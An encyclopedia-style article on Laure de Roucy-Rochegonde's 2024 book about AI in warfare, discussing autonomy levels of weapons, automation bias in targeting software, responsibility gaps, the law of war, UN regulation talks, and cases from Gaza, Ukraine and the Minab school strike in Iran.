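# Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde's "La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle" (2024)

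## The book, its author and the questions it asks

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde's *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle: Quand les machines prennent les armes* (2024) is a French book about military robots and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war. The title translates as "War in the Age of Artificial Intelligence: When Machines Take Up Arms". Presses universitaires de France (PUF), an academic publisher, released the 342-page book on 16 October 2024 (ISBN 978-2-13-087098-2).

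### The author and her other work

De Roucy-Rochegonde is a political scientist at the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), a research institute in Paris. She was a junior editor at the consultancy Roland Berger before she joined Ifri in 2019, and she then worked on military AI and arms control in Ifri's Center for Security Studies. According to Ifri, she has directed its Center for Geopolitics of Technology since February 2024. She also teaches the ethics of war and arms control at Sciences Po and at the University of Paris 2 Panthéon-Assas. The book was her first, according to the notice for a conference she gave with Ferey in October 2025, *Gaza, Ukraine. How AI and drones are transforming the violence of war*. She published her earlier work as Laure de Rochegonde.

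Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde holds a doctorate in political science, on a subject close to the book's. An Ifri biography from her time as a doctoral student at Sciences Po listed her field as the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons and international negotiations on advanced arms. It is unclear whether the book is a reworked version of her thesis, since neither Ifri's biographies nor the library records connect the two.

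Several shorter pieces led up to the book. De Rochegonde's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War*, published in January 2020, examines whether "killer robots" can comply with the law of war, the international rules on the use of force in armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law). It opens with a remark by Florence Parly, then French armed forces minister, that "Terminator will not parade on July 14", meaning that France would not develop such weapons. In 2021, according to the journal platform Cairn.info, she reviewed *I, Warbot* by Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London whose simulations of nuclear crises she cited five years later.

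The longest of these pieces is *Deus ex machina*, de Rochegonde's Ifri study of May 2022. She wrote it under a research contract steered by the staffs of the three French armed services, and it ends with recommendations to them. The title refers to the crane that lowered a god onto the Greek stage to resolve a hopeless plot. She argued that autonomy would not rescue the French forces in that way from shrinking numbers and lower public tolerance for casualties, but that they still needed it. She advised France to become the best "fast follower" behind the United States, China and Russia.

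De Roucy-Rochegonde's tone on military AI has changed. In 2022 she wrote that fully autonomous weapons were neither wanted nor possible for the time being, and that precise technical specifications prevented a loss of control. In her September 2026 article, *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, she was concerned that human judgement was already failing to keep up with the pace of operations and the volume of data. The book came out between the two articles, so neither necessarily reflects its position.

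### Five questions

The publisher's summary of the book begins with the progress of AI and robotics, which could lead to military robots able to use force on their own. It then lists five questions without answering them. This section pairs the book's questions with reasoning from de Roucy-Rochegonde's articles and gives the articles' dates.

The summary opens with the question of whether anyone can fully control a means of war whose purpose is to keep humans out of danger. The French officers whom de Roucy-Rochegonde interviewed for the 2022 study insisted that commanders would keep the authority to choose and approve targets in all circumstances. But Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024) observed in *De l'Ukraine à Gaza*, an article that Ifri published five weeks before the book, that new military uses of AI came with less and less human control.

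The next two questions are what the use of these technologies implies in general, and how it affects the people who use them, the adversaries who face them and the relation between attacker and attacked. Soldiers have traditionally been permitted to kill partly because they accept the risk of dying, and de Roucy-Rochegonde argued in 2026 that this risk is no longer mutual when one side sends robots. An operator far from the target may also find killing easier.

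The fourth question is whether such weapons alter relations between states, and also the bond between a state and its citizens. In 2022, de Rochegonde described an arms race dominated by the United States and China, with Russia close behind. She also noted a French official assessment that military AI could instead help weaker powers catch up, because it is fairly cheap and easy to master. Governments that fight with conscripts or volunteers need people willing to serve and a public willing to accept losses, and robots reduce both needs. In the 2026 article she quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who warned in 1970 that an army of robots might let one man destroy anyone at the push of a button, without the support of others.

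Finally, the doubts she listed in 2022 concerned three principles of the law of war: distinction (attack combatants, not civilians), proportionality (do not cause civilian harm out of scale with the military gain) and precaution (take feasible steps to spare civilians). She added the right to life and respect for human dignity, which are as much moral as legal matters. In theory, a weapon could pass every test of accuracy and still fail to respect human dignity.

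### When a weapon is autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This follows the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which de Rochegonde quoted in her 2020 paper.

An armed drone with a camera and software that recognises tanks could operate in three modes. In the first, the drone sends its operator a picture of what the software classes as a tank, and fires only if the operator approves. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". In the second, the drone attacks on its own unless the operator, who is watching, stops it in time. The human is then "on the loop". In the third, the drone attacks whatever matches its description of a tank and nobody can call it back, so the human is "out of the loop".

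The aircraft, camera and explosive may be identical in all three cases. Autonomy is therefore hard to verify from the outside, since an inspector who examined the drone on the ground would learn little about the mode in which its owners meant to fly it. De Rochegonde pointed out that the fighting in Ukraine from 2014 had shown how easily jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that needs approval for each shot is useless without that link, which gives its owners a practical reason to choose the last mode, in which it can finish the mission alone.

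Her 2022 study also contains a finer scale, by Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy. It has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the operator does about firing |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Moves and aims under remote control | Fires the weapon |
| L1 | Copies the operator's movements and aim | Fires first; the system fires only at the same target |
| L2 | Finds its own route and detects possible targets | Chooses the targets and authorises fire |
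| L3 | Moves and recognises objects by itself, then proposes a target | Authorises fire |
| L4 | Selects a target and opens fire | Can switch the system off and take back control |
| L5 | Selects a target and opens fire | Cannot stop it, short of destroying it |

The three modes of the imaginary drone correspond to L3, L4 and L5. Berthier judged in 2019 that all military powers, and even some armed groups, had mastered the technology for L0 to L2, while the higher levels existed mostly as research demonstrators.

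Definitions differ on where autonomy begins on this scale. In 2022, de Rochegonde wrote that a weapon is "heteronomous", or governed by something outside it, as long as a human is in or on the loop, and that only L5 weapons should be called autonomous. The US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons more broadly. Its definition covers an L4 drone, because the drone needs no further human action to attack, even though a human could intervene.

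She drew a second distinction between automation and autonomy, which does not depend on who approves the shot. A machine that travels by itself from one point to another is automated. It is autonomous if it can also get round an obstacle and find its way again, or take a new route altogether. In engineering terms the difference is one of degree, since both machines run on programs that people wrote for a purpose.

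These choices of definition affect claims about which weapons exist. In 2022 she said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and would not in the near future. One of her examples was the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built and South Korea placed on its border with the North. She described the gun as able to spot targets and open fire without an order, but classed it as highly automated because the South Koreans had never used it that way and because it could neither move nor adapt to a new environment. Those are reasonable grounds for caution about the label "killer robot", but they don't count under the American definition, which does not require a weapon to move or adapt.

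Her other example supports her argument better. In November 2020, news media around the world reported that an Israeli "killer robot" had shot the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. It later emerged that a human operator had controlled the machine gun remotely and made the decision to shoot. Sophisticated AI software corrected the aim for the delay in the video link, the speed of Fakhrizadeh's car and the recoil of the gun.

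The 2022 statement is now out of date. On 10 June 2026, the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, in a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The opening of de Roucy-Rochegonde's 2026 article mentions this disclosure. The test took place in the year the book was published, but the news came out long after publication.

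The word "select" can also suggest a machine that sets its own mission, and the phrase "of their own accord" in the book's summary encourages that reading. The officers interviewed in 2022 had a narrower meaning in mind, in which people define a group of permitted targets and authorise the attack, and the weapon then picks one target from the group and the point of impact. For this reason de Rochegonde recommended using different words for the capacities of computers and those of human beings. The weapon has much more room to choose if the permitted target is "any armed man in this valley" than if it is "one of these four tanks".

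### Decision-support systems and automation bias

Much military AI is used outside weapons, for example in decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions while a person formally decides. Suppose now that the drone carries no explosive and only films. Its pictures go to a headquarters, where software combines them with satellite images and intercepted phone calls to produce a ranked list of buildings to strike. An officer approves a building on the list and a pilot bombs it. No weapon here is autonomous, but the software plays a large part in choosing the building.

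In 2022, De Rochegonde largely left aside aids to command and intelligence to concentrate on weapon systems themselves, though she acknowledged that these aids also contribute to lethal effects. The 2026 article focuses on them because armies have used them in recent wars, above all in Gaza and Iran.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems call for different evidence. Little is publicly known about autonomous weapons in combat, so the case for or against them rests mainly on legal and moral argument, prototypes, and announcements by armies and manufacturers. For decision-support systems, there are journalists' investigations into actual bombing campaigns. These can show how long officers spent on each target, but not whether an L5 drone would tell a soldier from a farmer. A treaty that banned every autonomous weapon could still leave target-recommendation software untouched, since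 a human approves its output.

The value of that signature depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. In 2022 de Roucy-Rochegonde saw two opposite dangers in the "black box", her term for AI whose results even its programmers cannot explain. Soldiers who do not understand a system might distrust it and not use it, or they might trust it too much. By 2026 the second danger had become the main one. As she described it, operations speed up and the volume of data grows, so the operator has little time for each case. The operator knows what kinds of intelligence feed the system, such as drone images or intercepted calls, but not which items led it to a particular target, and so has nothing specific to check. Since the machine has processed far more data than any person could, disagreeing with it also seems presumptuous, which makes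 it easier to approve the target.

Under those conditions, she argued, the human in the loop risks keeping only residual control, in practice a right of veto. The same can happen with the armed drone. Its rules of use place it at L3, where it must wait for a person's approval before acting. If the operator approves every picture within a few seconds, the results will hardly differ from those of an L4 drone that nobody stops.

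## Human control, responsibility and regulation

If the person in the loop can only veto, it is harder to say who should answer for a wrongful strike or who made the judgements the law of war requires. De Roucy-Rochegonde's concerns about responsibility and regulation therefore depend largely on her argument about control.

### How approval becomes a veto

De Roucy-Rochegonde traced the loss of control to short deadlines, opaque software and automation bias. She added that people who hand a mental task to a device gradually get worse at doing it themselves, an effect psychologists call cognitive offloading. Her example is satellite navigation. Studies found that heavy GPS users made less use of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. An officer who has spent years approving a machine's choices might likewise lose the skill of finding targets, and with it the ability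 to notice a bad one. This is plausible, but she cited no study of targeting officers.

The time pressure also has causes other than software. An army could let a program draw up a target list in an hour and spend the days saved checking it. Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde linked the hasty checks in Gaza to the pressure on Israeli forces to strike fast and hard after the attack of 7 October 2023. Designers could also make the system less opaque, for example by having it show the officer which phone call or image counted most towards a recommendation. Air defence leaves much less room for choice, because the speed of the incoming missile sets the time limit.

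A veto can also be a real form of control. An officer who rejects one target in five, mostly for good reasons, has far more influence than one who rejects none. How often officers reject targets, and how often those rejections later prove correct, would therefore show how much control remains, but armies rarely publish such figures.

Even an attentive operator may lose control in other ways. In 2024 Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde warned that an enemy could corrupt the data behind a drone's software, lure the drone off course or take it over remotely. A system that kept learning during a mission might also react in ways its users did not expect or want. They concluded that a human in the loop does not guarantee "meaningful control", a phrase that diplomats often use but have never agreed how to define. It roughly means that a person understands the weapon and the situation and has enough time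 to make a real decision.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held fully answerable. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's article *Killer Robots* (2007), which de Roucy-Rochegonde drew on in 2026. Sparrow started from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that nobody can fairly answer for deaths caused by autonomous weapons.

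Suppose an army launches an armed drone at level L5, where nobody can call it back, and it destroys a farmer's tractor that its software has classified as a tank. The operator switched the drone on but did not choose the tractor. At L3, the operator would have approved the target from a picture, and a court could find that approval careless only if the operator had the time and information to notice the mistake.

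The commander decided to send the drone to that valley. If she knew that farmers were ploughing there, or that the software confused tractors with tanks, she took a risk with their lives and should answer for it. Responsibility is harder to assign if the drone had passed its tests and she had no reason to expect this error. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a commander for a choice the weapon made and she could not have controlled.

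The engineer may have warned the army about the error rate, and the army may have used the drone anyway. The engineer also cannot foresee everything the software will do if it learns from experience. Nobody can punish the drone itself in any meaningful sense. De Roucy-Rochegonde also considered the supplier of outdated data when she asked who was responsible for the deaths at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. A supplier who sells an old map as a current one is at fault. But if the map was correct on delivery and the army never updated it, the army is at fault.

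De Roucy-Rochegonde described the result as a void of responsibility more than a dilution of it, because the only "agent" that selected the target cannot stand trial. Minab is a poor example of such a void, since her own list of candidates for blame includes an operator who authorised the strike. Many people may share the blame there, which makes a trial difficult, but there are still people to answer for the deaths.

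The main reply to Sparrow is that commanders and states are already responsible for the weapons they choose to field. A commander who fires artillery cannot steer each shell once fired, but she is responsible for the decision to fire into that area. On this view, the wrongful act is launching a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

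This reply deals with much of the problem, but it works better for compensation than for punishment. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and a commander who relied on a well-tested drone may have had neither. Wars fought without autonomous weapons also involve deaths for which nobody is guilty, such as when a shell has a hidden defect. Autonomous weapons would create a new moral problem if they made such deaths much more common, which depends on how predictable the weapons are in combat.

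Decision-support systems create the opposite risk, that too much blame falls on one person. The officer who signed off is easy to identify, even if she had only seconds to decide and could not see the evidence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote in 2006 about the design of decision-support systems. De Roucy-Rochegonde summarises her as arguing that perceiving reality through a machine gives a person a "moral buffer" against the consequences. The enemy's death seems less concrete, so causing it becomes morally easier and more likely.

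De Roucy-Rochegonde supported this with the work of Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who argued that people kill more readily at greater distance, and with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. Milgram's volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. About 65% went up to the maximum when the victim was in another room, but only 30% did when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Distance can also be psychological, and she argued that autonomous weapons would increase this distance, since a machine could decide when to use force and against whom without anyone feeling the moral burden.

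The thickness of the buffer depends on the job. A drone operator may be thousands of kilometres away, but often watches a man for days and then sees his body on the screen. A gunner 20 kilometres from the target may never see it at all. The buffer is probably thicker for an officer who approves a name and a score on a list, and thickest for a commander who sends out an L5 drone and reads a report the next morning. What people see therefore seems to matter at least as much as their distance from the target. Designers could make the buffer thinner by showing the expected number of civilian deaths next to the button. Milgram's experiments are only indirect evidence, because his volunteers were civilians obeying a scientist in a laboratory.

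### What the law of war requires

The law of war's rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, although the law does not mention autonomy. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Distinction is easiest for a machine when the target is an object with a known shape, such as a tank in a desert. It is much harder when a fighter wears ordinary clothes and only his behaviour sets him apart from civilians. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target, even though he is still in uniform. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian, so a lawful weapon would also need to measure its own uncertainty reliably.

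Software can handle only part of a proportionality judgement. It can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military advantage of destroying the building depends on the commander's plan, which may change within the hour. There is also no formula for how many civilian deaths that advantage would justify. An army could set a limit in advance, such as no strike likely to kill more than two civilians, but it would then be applying a single human judgement to hundreds of different cases. Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde criticised Israel's use of AI in Gaza on similar grounds. In their view, the software rationalised a targeting doctrine that permitted many civilian deaths and was already legally suspect.

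The duty of precaution includes calling off an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian. An operator can do this at L4 if she is paying attention, but nobody can at L5, so compliance would depend entirely on the weapon's ability to detect its own mistake. An army can make the duty easier to meet by limiting where the weapon operates, for how long and against what kinds of target. For example, an autonomous torpedo that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of ocean raises few of these problems.

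States that have joined the protocol must also check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. A weapon that keeps learning in the field becomes somewhat different from the one the reviewers tested. Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde asked whether anyone could guarantee such a system's reliability over time.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the opposing case in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, arguing that machines could obey the law better than soldiers. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because he could die if he waits. A robot has no life to protect, so its makers can program it to wait until the driver's intentions are clear, and it will not take revenge for a dead friend. Russian officials have used a version of this argument. De Roucy-Rochegonde noted that in April 2020 Vitaly Davydov of the Russian Foundation for Advanced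 Research Projects said that robots would gradually replace soldiers and could act faster, more precisely and more selectively.

Arkin's argument is serious, because fear and anger do lead soldiers to kill civilians. But the robot he describes is hypothetical, and its lack of fear and anger would be of little use if it could not tell a frightened driver from an attacker. Greater precision also might not reduce the total harm. If an army makes 100 strikes and 10 hit the wrong target, software that halves the error rate prevents five of those mistakes. If the same software lets the army make 400 strikes, 20 hit the wrong target. Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde thought something like this was happening in Ukraine and Gaza, where AI allowed armies to target more people, faster and more cheaply.

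### Her proposals compared with French and US policy

De Roucy-Rochegonde has argued more fully for the need for rules than for any particular rule. The publisher's summary of the book includes the question of whether full control is possible but proposes no regulation. In the 2024 article, Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde observed that Israel and Ukraine both described their wars as fights for survival and took this as permission to drop some ethical precautions. Other states and armed groups could treat these practices as precedents and go further. The article ends with a call for urgent regulation of military AI but gives no detailed rules.

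Her February 2025 paper, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, was about AI in general. According to Ifri's summary, she argued that governments needed to harmonise their efforts and that the AI summit in Paris that month was a chance to agree on a global framework for AI in the public interest. The summit ended with a non-binding declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

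France distinguishes between fully and partly autonomous lethal systems, a distinction its armed forces ministry's ethics committee adopted in 2021. A fully autonomous system, as France defines it, could change its own mission or rules of use and act outside the chain of command. France has said it will not develop or use such weapons. A partly autonomous system may find and attack targets by itself within limits set by a commander, and France allows it under conditions. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states proposed the same approach in the UN talks, with a ban on fully autonomous systems and regulation of partly autonomous ones.

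The French ban covers very little, because it applies to weapons that don't follow orders, which armies have little use for anyway. An L4 drone is clearly outside the ban, and even an L5 drone might be permitted if a commander had fixed its targets and area beforehand. De Roucy-Rochegonde's own 2022 definition, which counts only L5 weapons as autonomous, is also narrow, but slightly less so.

US Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may exercise that judgement before launch, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. It does not ban any category of weapon, but senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive covers more weapons than the French ban,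 but it is an internal policy, and the department can change it or waive the review without outside approval.

Both policies focus on weapons and mostly do not cover software that recommends targets. To address de Roucy-Rochegonde's concern about control, rules would have to cover the conditions under which people approve targets, for instance by setting a minimum review time for each target or requiring the system to display its evidence.

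### The UN talks and the states that resist a treaty

Non-governmental organisations put autonomous weapons on the international agenda in 2012 with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Discussions began in the UN Human Rights Council, then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde recounted that the CCW's members created a group of government experts in 2016 to discuss the issue. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban in 2018.

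The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and support there has been much easier to win. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states backed a new one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions show what most governments want but are not binding.

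At the CCW expert talks in September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. On 22 October, 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate a treaty. Under the Irish-led plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and present a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

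The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that Guterres asked in a video message for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Most states at the conference supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text then became weaker. On the last night, it called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

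Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed to the public, so his account of who objected to what needs some caution. The outcome is not in dispute. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, states agreed to two more years of discussion on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might take a more pessimistic view. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

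Russia, the United States and Israel led the resistance. ABC News attributed the Russian and American position to wanting more freedom to develop these weapons. Bot Mutiny reported that the US government largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war. Directive 3000.09 already works this way. Russia also has a military reason to resist because, as de Roucy-Rochegonde noted, it has openly pursued a gradual withdrawal of people from the battlefield since 2015. The United Kingdom did not join the Irish-led call either, and has argued that existing law is enough.

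Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state could veto it. Governments did this for the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have the same weakness, since the states with the most advanced programmes would probably stay out and their neighbours would then hesitate to disarm.

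### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November 2026, as the Geneva conference neared its end, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about an agreement that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reached at their meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent, who had returned from the talks, said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

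In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden set a narrower precedent by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of the meeting. The Shenzhen agreement appears to cover all military decisions, but Bessent's wording was less strict on autonomy. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). A single drone attacking a single vehicle would probably not count as a major action. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a list is certainly "involved", but she may have only the veto that de Roucy-Rochegonde described.

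## Targeting, decision speed and escalation: evidence from wars and simulations

When the book appeared in October 2024, most public evidence about AI in combat came from Ukraine and Gaza. Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde had just compared the two wars. In their account, Ukraine used AI to offset Russia's greater numbers, while Israel used it to press its advantage over a much weaker enemy.

### Ukraine and Gaza in 2024

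Drones film far more than people can watch. The CIA estimated that it would take 24 years to view everything American drones recorded over Afghanistan and Iraq in 2009. Ukraine's software therefore combines drone video with satellite images, photographs from the ground and social media posts to find Russian soldiers and equipment. One Ukrainian system, Skykit, works as a mobile intelligence centre and plans strikes that a unit can carry out without contacting its chain of command. These examples show that the software is useful to an outnumbered army, but they do not show how often a drone, rather than a person, chose the target.

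The evidence from Gaza is more detailed. As Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde described it, the Israeli army used a program called Habsora to pick out buildings to target and another, Lavender, to pick out people. Lavender estimated how likely each resident was to belong to an armed group by comparing their communications with those of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Changing phone numbers often would raise the estimate. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person came home, so that they could bomb the house.

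The two authors saw a basic flaw in this method, because journalists and human rights activists also change phones often, and people who had fled the bombing were using whatever phones they could find. The software marked some people just because they had the same name as a militant or belonged to the same WhatsApp group.

Much of this comes from *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked directly with AI targeting during the war, according to Common Dreams. The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. In a summary on Longreads (2024), one officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Officers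 spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. One officer working eight-hour shifts would finish in 26 days, and a team of ten in less than three. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants or had only a loose connection to an armed group. The 20-second check would have caught few of these errors, because it could remove a woman the software had marked by mistake but not a male journalist with several phones.

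These totals are rough. The 37,000 is the number of people the software marked, not the number officers reviewed or the army bombed, and the 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of the routine. Still, the length of the list helps explain the short checks. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 100 officers 46 working days.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to The Guardian. It said the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It added that its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful.

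The IDF and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender does. Their accounts of the checks could both be true, since the IDF described its rules and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, it is not a clear case of automation bias. According to +972, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. Some officers may have trusted the machine too much, but their commanders had also decided that they did not need to check it, and training that corrects misplaced trust would not reverse that decision.

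### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

De Roucy-Rochegonde opened her 2026 article with two newer events from Ukraine. On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that, for the first time in history, his army had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. This does not show that the machines were autonomous, because people may have steered all of them from a distance.

The other event was Kokhanovskyy's disclosure of the deadly 2024 drone test. The operators set the drones to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about the New Scientist article that broke the story. If so, the drones were autonomous weapons under any of the usual definitions.

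De Roucy-Rochegonde presented the killings as fact. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) was more careful, still writing "if confirmed" two months after the disclosure. The public evidence is essentially one industry figure's account of a test two years earlier, which is also weak evidence of regular use. Tom's Hardware reported that Ukraine bans drones from targeting people without human control in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule.

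### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. De Roucy-Rochegonde wrote that the campaign hit more than 900 targets in 12 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the US company Palantir. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that both countries' militaries used Maven.

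Striking 900 targets in twelve hours works out at one every 48 seconds. This rate does not show how long officers spent on each target, because several targets can be reviewed at the same time. If each review took an hour, the staff would need 75 reviews under way at any time to keep up that pace, which is feasible for a large military headquarters. If each review took 20 seconds, a single officer could approve every target at that pace and have time to spare.

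Officers may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. By 11 March the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel about 3,400, a combined average of roughly 740 a day. The pace in de Roucy-Rochegonde's example was more than twice that, as one would expect if the two countries started with a list they had already prepared. Planners surely gave some targets far more attention than others. She noted that the campaign killed 14 of the 15 highest-ranking figures in the Iranian regime, and planners probably spent more than a minute choosing each of them.

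### The school in Minab

US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, at about 10:45 local time, an hour after the first strikes. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reconstructed the attack from satellite images, videos and interviews with people outside Iran or in contact with the town. Staff had begun calling parents at around 10:00, but many pupils came from surrounding villages and their families could not reach them in time.

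The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, where the attack damaged or destroyed at least 12 structures. In 2013 the school building was still inside the base's perimeter, but by 2016 new walls separated it from the base and it had three gates of its own. Satellite images from later years show painted walls and grounds like those of other local schools, and people outside the entrances on school days.

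De Roucy-Rochegonde gave the toll as 168 dead, most of them schoolgirls, a figure that is plausible but not settled. It came from the Iranian authorities, and Amnesty International could not confirm it without access to the country. Another account of Amnesty's research, its own *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*, attributes a figure of 156 to the same authorities. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, 182 people in all, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story carried by KSL. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths.

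Her description of the victims also needs correcting. An Iranian judicial news agency listed 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents among the dead. Most were children, but by this count girls were a minority.

She wrote that Amnesty had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence that no AI program had flagged as such. Amnesty said only that US forces "may have relied on outdated intelligence", and it asked investigators to examine how those forces had used AI. CNN's sources, who had firmer information from the preliminary US inquiry, said that US Central Command had worked out the target coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

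By the time her article came out, there was also reason to doubt that the software had missed the problem. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarised a July CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency"; a later CNN article in Egypt Independent said they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database. The alerts may have come from ordinary software rather than AI, so her sentence could be literally true, but it is misleading.

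The original error is an old kind of intelligence failure that can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners confused it with a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. In CNN's account, commanders ignored a machine's warning because they were in a hurry, which is almost the reverse of automation bias.

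Some evidence supports her reading too. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan's summary of the report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), investigators blamed old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, which was doing work that had once taken analysts hours. In that time, an analyst might have opened a recent photograph and seen a playground. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

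Although automation did not cause the error, it may therefore have removed a chance to catch it. It could instead have helped officers notice the error. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* pointed out that platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt users to check newer images. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so it remains unclear how much officers relied on Maven's recommendation.

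### Speed and strategic stability

Strategic stability exists when rival powers have little reason to strike first or escalate in a crisis. De Roucy-Rochegonde fears that AI will undermine it by leaving too little time for restraint. She imagines a confrontation between two powers with equally advanced systems. One side detects a movement and responds, the other side's software treats the response as a new threat, and the exchange becomes too fast for anyone to follow. Either side would fall behind if it stopped to consult a person, so both have a reason not to.

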